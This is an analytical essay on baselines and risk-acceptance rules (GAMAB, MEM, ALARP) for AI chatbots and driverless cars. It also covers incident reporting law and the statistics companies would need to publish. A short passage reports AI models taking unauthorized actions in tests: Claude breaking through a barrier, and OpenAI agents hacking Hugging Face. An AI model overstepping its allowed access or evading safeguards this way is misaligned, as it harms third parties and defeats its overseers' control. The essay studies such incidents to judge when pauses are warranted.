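The word "overall" matters because a new train may be worse in a fire if it is sufficiently better in a collision. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a review for the EU's maritime agency, points out that the result depends on which existing systems one chooses for the comparison. American regulators have a similar rule for medical devices, under which manufacturers must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System* (2021).

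A related rule for automated cars is a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines this as fewer injuries and deaths than with a state-of-the-art car driven by a human. This is a stricter standard than a comparison with the average car on the road, which may be ten years old and lack automatic braking.

MEM stands for minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is children and teenagers between about 5 and 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and lets a new system add at most 5%:

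maximum added risk = 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001, or 10 deaths per million people a year

The 5% figure is based on the assumption that a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems at once. Unlike GAMAB, MEM limits the risk to an individual and doesn't depend on how dangerous the previous system was.

ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable" and comes from British law. In 1949 a court ruled that an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If D is the factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate and V is the value of preventing one death, a measure is required when

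cost ≤ D × deaths prevented × V

The law doesn't fix D. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines this test with two limits. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. Spouge and Skjong give the upper limit for the public as 1 death per 10,000 people a year and the lower limit as 1 per million. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000.

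### One harm rate, three answers

Suppose a health chatbot replaces a telephone advice line, and each has 10 million users. Bad advice from the phone line killed 30 users per million each year, and bad advice from the chatbot kills 20 per million. The company could make the chatbot ask more questions, which would cost $300 million a year and lower its rate to 14. (All these inputs are invented.)

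| Rule | Test | Result | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAMAB | Is 20 per million no more than 30? | Yes | Keep the chatbot as it is |
| MEM | Is 20 per million no more than 10? | No | Withdraw it or halve the risk |
| ALARP | Is there a fix at a proportionate cost? | Yes | Keep the chatbot, but fix it |

The fix would prevent 60 deaths a year, at a cost of $5 million per death prevented. Spouge and Skjong estimated the value of preventing a death at about $7 million, so the fix is worth its cost even if D is only 1. If the fix cost $3 billion a year, or $50 million per death prevented, the company could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

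MEM leads to a bad decision here. Even the improved chatbot would fail it, at 14 deaths per million, but if its users went back to the phone line, 300 people a year would die instead of 140. The phone line also fails MEM, so applying the rule consistently would leave people with neither service.

An individual limit is still useful when the risk is concentrated. Suppose half of the chatbot's 200 deaths occur among 200,000 users with a severe mental illness. Their risk is 100 ÷ 200,000, or 1 in 2,000 a year, which is five times the British limit for the public. The company would miss this under GAMAB if it compared only overall averages. ALARP with its upper limit, applied separately to the groups most at risk, is therefore the best of the three for an AI company.

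European railways in effect hold the rate of accidents steady, so the number of accidents may rise as traffic grows. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic control, adopted the stricter aim that the number of accidents should not rise even if there are more flights. If the invented chatbot grew to 16 million users, it would cause 320 deaths a year, more than the 300 before, though it would still be safer per user than the phone line. Holding the rate steady is fairer if the new users had an equally risky alternative. If they had no need for such a service, it is fairer to hold the count steady.

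Many AI companies judge marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline they choose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can let the absolute risk rise without anyone noticing. If each of five releases adds 20% to the risk of the one before, every step may look small, but the final risk is about 2.5 times the original (1.2^5). Measuring every release against the same starting point would show the full increase.

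The rules also need a number for acceptable risk, and AI companies rarely give one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends ALARP for the most advanced AI, partly because multiplying probability by severity seems to give an infinite risk if a model has any chance of causing human extinction. But ALARP doesn't solve that problem, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Using a finite severity makes it possible to calculate the risk. If eight billion lives were at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year, and preventing them would be worth $56 billion a year at $7 million per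 life. The probability would be little more than a guess, so the calculation is better for showing how much is at stake than for setting a budget.

### Risks people choose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out how much risk society accepts by looking at the risks it already took. He measured them in deaths per person-hour of exposure and compared them with estimates of each activity's benefits. He concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that people use the risk of dying from disease, about one death per million person-hours, as a yardstick for other risks.

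If people accept that level for a sport, Starr's ratio implies they would accept one death per billion person-hours from something imposed on them. For people exposed during all 8,760 hours of the year, that is about 8.8 deaths per million people a year, which happens to be close to the MEM limit.

The unit matters a lot here too. If each user of the invented health chatbot spends two hours a year with it, the 200 deaths occur over 20 million hours of use, or one per 100,000 hours. That is ten times the hourly risk from disease, although the yearly risk per user is only 20 in a million.

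*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated Starr's analysis with his own data and found the results far too sensitive to his assumptions. Starr had proposed that acceptable risk rises with the third power of the benefit. Otway and Cohen fitted curves to his points and got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. The two curves cross, so the gap can't be a constant factor of 1,000. The involuntary curve also rested on only four points, one of which Starr had placed arbitrarily. He had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave $100.

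The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues objected to the idea that people accept whatever risks they live with. In 1978 they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. Respondents generally considered the existing risks too high and saw little systematic relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefit. But they would accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, which partly supported Starr's view. Nine characteristics of a risk also helped explain how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

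Starr had claimed less than some of his readers thought. In January 1970, he wrote to the biologist Joshua Lederberg that he had "made no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria" and had only described how society had traded risk against benefit in the past.

The factor of 1,000 is too unreliable to use for AI, but whether someone chose a risk still matters. Companies should count harm to users, such as robotaxi passengers, separately from harm to bystanders, such as pedestrians, who didn't choose to use the product. Choosing to use a chatbot also isn't the same as accepting its risks, especially for a user who is manic or doesn't know what those risks are.

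### Matching the comparison to the decision

No single baseline works for every decision:

| Decision | Comparison that should decide it |
| --- | --- |
| Warning a user | Risk to similar users with the warning and without it |
| Releasing a model | Harm with the model and without it, with limits on the risk to any group and on catastrophic risk |
| Fixing a known fault | The same product with the fix and without it |
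| Pausing a system | Harm expected while the company investigates and harm caused by the pause |
| Ordering a recall | The product with the defect and without it |
| Estimating the public health burden | Total harm in the population with the system and without it |
| Deciding a lawsuit | What happened to this person and what would have happened otherwise |

Whether to warn a user depends on that user's risk and how much the warning would help, not on the average user's risk. One unnecessary warning does little harm, so warnings can be worthwhile even if many of the people who see them don't need them. A detector whose flags are correct only 39% of the time may be accurate enough to justify showing a helpline number, but not calling the police. Warning everyone would make the warnings less effective, because people learn to ignore messages that rarely apply to them.

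Before a release, the company has to ask what people would use otherwise, since withholding a flawed model does harm if the alternative is worse. But net harm can't be the only test, because a model that improves millions of medical decisions and also helps one person build a biological weapon might have a good average until the attack happens. The limits on group risk and catastrophic risk are meant to cover cases that an average would hide.

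When a company knows about a fault in its product, it can leave the product as it is or fix it. It should compare those two options by estimating how much harm the fix would prevent, what it would cost and whether it could create new faults. The old model and a human are not useful comparisons here, because the company isn't considering either as an alternative.

A pause can also do harm. At the crash rates in the IIHS study, replacing four million driverless Waymo miles with human driving would lead to about 11 more crashes (4 × (4.06 − 1.28)). A pause is justified if it would probably prevent more harm during the investigation than it would cause. Pausing a chatbot could leave people without advice they need, while pausing the training of an unreleased model takes nothing away from current users.

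A recall concerns a particular defect, so the regulator needs to know how many products have it, how often it causes failures and what happens when they fail. How the whole fleet compares with other cars is mostly irrelevant. The defect rate still matters because American courts have generally required more than a trivial number of failures before calling a part defective, though they have been stricter about failures that make a driver lose control.

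A health ministry needs the total number of cases that would not have occurred without the system. In an invented example, a chatbot harms 5,000 people and prevents harm to 4,000 others, so the net burden is 1,000. But the ministry should publish all three figures, since the 5,000 will need treatment regardless of how many others benefited.

In many civil lawsuits, the claimant has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. If relative risk (RR) is the only evidence, lawyers sometimes estimate the probability of causation as

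(RR − 1) ÷ RR

so it exceeds 50% only when the product more than doubles the risk. The H1N1 vaccine, with a relative risk of 2.35 for Guillain-Barré syndrome in the six weeks after vaccination, gives 1.35 ÷ 2.35 = 57%. If a chatbot raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, the probability would be only about 1% for an average case. But a court usually has much better evidence than the average, including what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it and how the person replied. A low average can't prove that the chatbot didn't contribute to this death. A claimant may also argue that the company could have used a safer design, in which case the comparison is again with the fixed product.

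### Why a good average doesn't excuse an avoidable fault

In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths, or one for every 21,000 cars. Spread over about a decade, that is about 12 deaths a year, which would never have stood out in national statistics because more than 36,000 people die on American roads annually. The switch was still worth replacing because a good one was cheap, even though many of these cars were probably safer overall than the older cars they replaced.

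The same applies to driverless cars. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 robotaxis because some had illegally driven past stopped school buses. Even if robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, driving past a stopped school bus still endangers children crossing the road.

Engineers have limited time, so if they try to fix every avoidable fault, a fix for a rare problem may delay one for a common problem. A fix can also do harm, as when a chatbot that refuses all questions about medication drives people to worse sources. These are good reasons to test fixes and rank them by the harm they prevent, and ALARP allows for such drawbacks. But they don't justify leaving an easy, well-tested fix unused because the average is already good.

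### Millions of miles or one event

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices in the United States, wants people to judge driverless cars by their overall record. GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard". He wanted people to rely on data from millions of miles rather than on "a single viral video" or an isolated incident.

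Adkins is right about whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, so one death would not suggest that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

But one event can be strong evidence when the expected number is small. Suppose a test fleet has driven only three million miles (an invented figure). At the human rate, we would expect 0.03 deaths, and the probability of at least one would be about 3%. A death would then be a good reason to suspect that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

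A single crash can also reveal something that the crash rate doesn't measure. In October 2023 a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her along the road. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash was enough to shut down Cruise's programme, and that a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian was enough to shut down Uber's, although such events may not represent driverless cars in general.

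Stopping Cruise was still reasonable. The car had tried to pull over with a person underneath it, and any other car with the same software might have done so too. California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which made the company's other assurances less credible. Cruise's overall record gave little reason to keep its cars on the road, because their crash rate in San Francisco was about four times that of Uber's human drivers. The crash didn't show that Waymo should stop too, since Waymo had different software and a much better record.

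In 2026, AI companies stopped some work after very few events. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the three incidents it disclosed in July. The company also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. Most training has since resumed.

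Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a low rate if the question is how often such tests go wrong, but the incidents also showed that a barrier Anthropic relied on had been open without its knowledge. Every later test behind a similar barrier carried the same risk, so it made sense to stop those tests until someone had checked the barriers.

According to Axios, OpenAI had also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could not have waited for a reliable failure rate without letting its agents break into more companies. The worst possible outcome was far more serious than what had happened, and the pause took no existing product away from users. The company lost time and probably delayed some useful work, which is a modest sacrifice if the fault could have recurred.

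A single event justifies a pause if it reveals a fault that other copies of the system probably share, if a repeat could be catastrophic, or if the company can no longer trust its own safeguards. It doesn't justify a pause if even a safe system would be expected to produce such an event occasionally. The pause should cover only what the fault affects and end once the fault is fixed, because a broader or longer one would be a ban, which needs its own justification.

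### Delusions and murders

A comparison can be useless even when its numbers are real. In an online debate, one participant had 115 confirmed cases of people who had developed strange relationships with chatbots, not all of them delusional, and guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in total. The participant noted that one case per 100,000 ChatGPT users would be 8,000 people, within that range. Another replied that chatbots compared well with humans, since the American murder rate is about 7.1 per 100,000 people a year.

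The murder rate and the chatbot rate differ in almost every respect. Every murder is a death, while the chatbot cases range from harmless obsession to serious illness. The murder rate covers one year in one country, and the chatbot rate is a total to date among users worldwide. The chatbot rate is also very uncertain, because counting only confirmed cases would make it 0.014 per 100,000.

By this standard, ChatGPT could contribute to nearly 57,000 cases (7.1 × 8,000) before it did worse than humans. A better reference class would be people whose delusions were encouraged by a friend, an online group or a religious leader. The comparison would use the same definition of a delusion, the same period and a count of everyone exposed to such encouragement. Nobody seems to have those data, but the murder rate is not a substitute, because no decision about chatbots depends on it.

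### What the law counts

Most current rules require companies to report events but not exposure:

| Rule | What it counts | Start | Exposure data required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | August 2026 in the original law | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Significant increases in less serious incidents and expected side effects | May 2021 | Yes |
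| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with the most advanced models | January 2026 | No |
| California's SB 243 | Referrals of chatbot users to crisis services | Law from January 2026, reports from July 2027 | No |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | General performance of authorised vehicles | Full system planned for late 2027 | In practice, yes |
| US Standing General Order | Crashes of vehicles with automated driving | 2021, with higher thresholds since June 2025 | No |

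Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems normally have up to 15 days to report one, but only 10 days after a death and 2 days after a disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

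SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers generally have 15 days to report these incidents to the state's emergency office. Claude's break-ins during tests injured nobody, so they probably wouldn't count as a loss of control under this law. A year without reports would therefore be weak evidence that the models had behaved well.

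SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Without the number of users, readers can't tell whether a rise in referrals only reflects a growing user base. Even the rate per user would be ambiguous, because it could fall if fewer users were in crisis or if the chatbot missed more of those who were.

The Medical Device Regulation comes closest to a proper monitoring system. A manufacturer has to state in advance how often it expects less serious incidents and report any statistically significant increase. If it expects 20 per million uses, ten million uses should produce 200, give or take about 28 by chance. A total of 240 would be a warning sign, unless use had grown to 12 million, in which case 240 would be the expected number. For devices above the lowest risk class, manufacturers must also compile sales volumes and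 estimates of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. But the manufacturer chooses the expected rate, and if it sets the rate too high, it may never have an increase to report.

For automated cars, the usual legal baseline is human driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated* (2025) finds this baseline in both EU and UN rules, but only the EU rules tie it to the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Britain's act sets a standard of "careful and competent" drivers and also requires the government to aim for better road safety with automated vehicles than there would be without them. This second baseline is a counterfactual for the whole country, so officials will need to know how far the vehicles drive and which journeys they replace.

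Teoh and colleagues note that federal officials created the American crash-reporting order mainly to find defects and possible recalls. Crash descriptions can serve that purpose without mileage, but the lack of mileage becomes a problem when people use the same reports to rank companies by safety.

### What companies would have to publish

For outsiders to calculate and compare rates, AI companies would have to publish at least the following, for each month and each model version:

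- the number of harmful events at each level of severity, with the definition used
- active users, conversations, messages and hours of use, or runs and hours of work for agents
- the number of opportunities for each harm, such as conversations about suicide or agent runs with access to the internet
- how many different people were affected, both in the month and over the past year
- the same figures for teenagers, heavy users and other groups at higher risk, where the company can identify them without invading their privacy
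- the detector's sensitivity and specificity, with their uncertainty, and the date of every change to it
- when the company learned of each serious fault, when it had a working fix and when it released it.

Driverless car operators would need to publish mileage by city and month, split by road type and by whether anyone was in the car.

Much of this would be inexpensive, because companies already count users and messages for their own purposes. Counting opportunities and measuring detector errors is harder, because someone has to read a sample of conversations or runs. Companies may object that monthly usage figures would help competitors. They could give the most sensitive figures to an independent auditor, who would publish only the rates. Readers could then check whether harm was growing faster than use, but they couldn't recalculate the rates with a different denominator.
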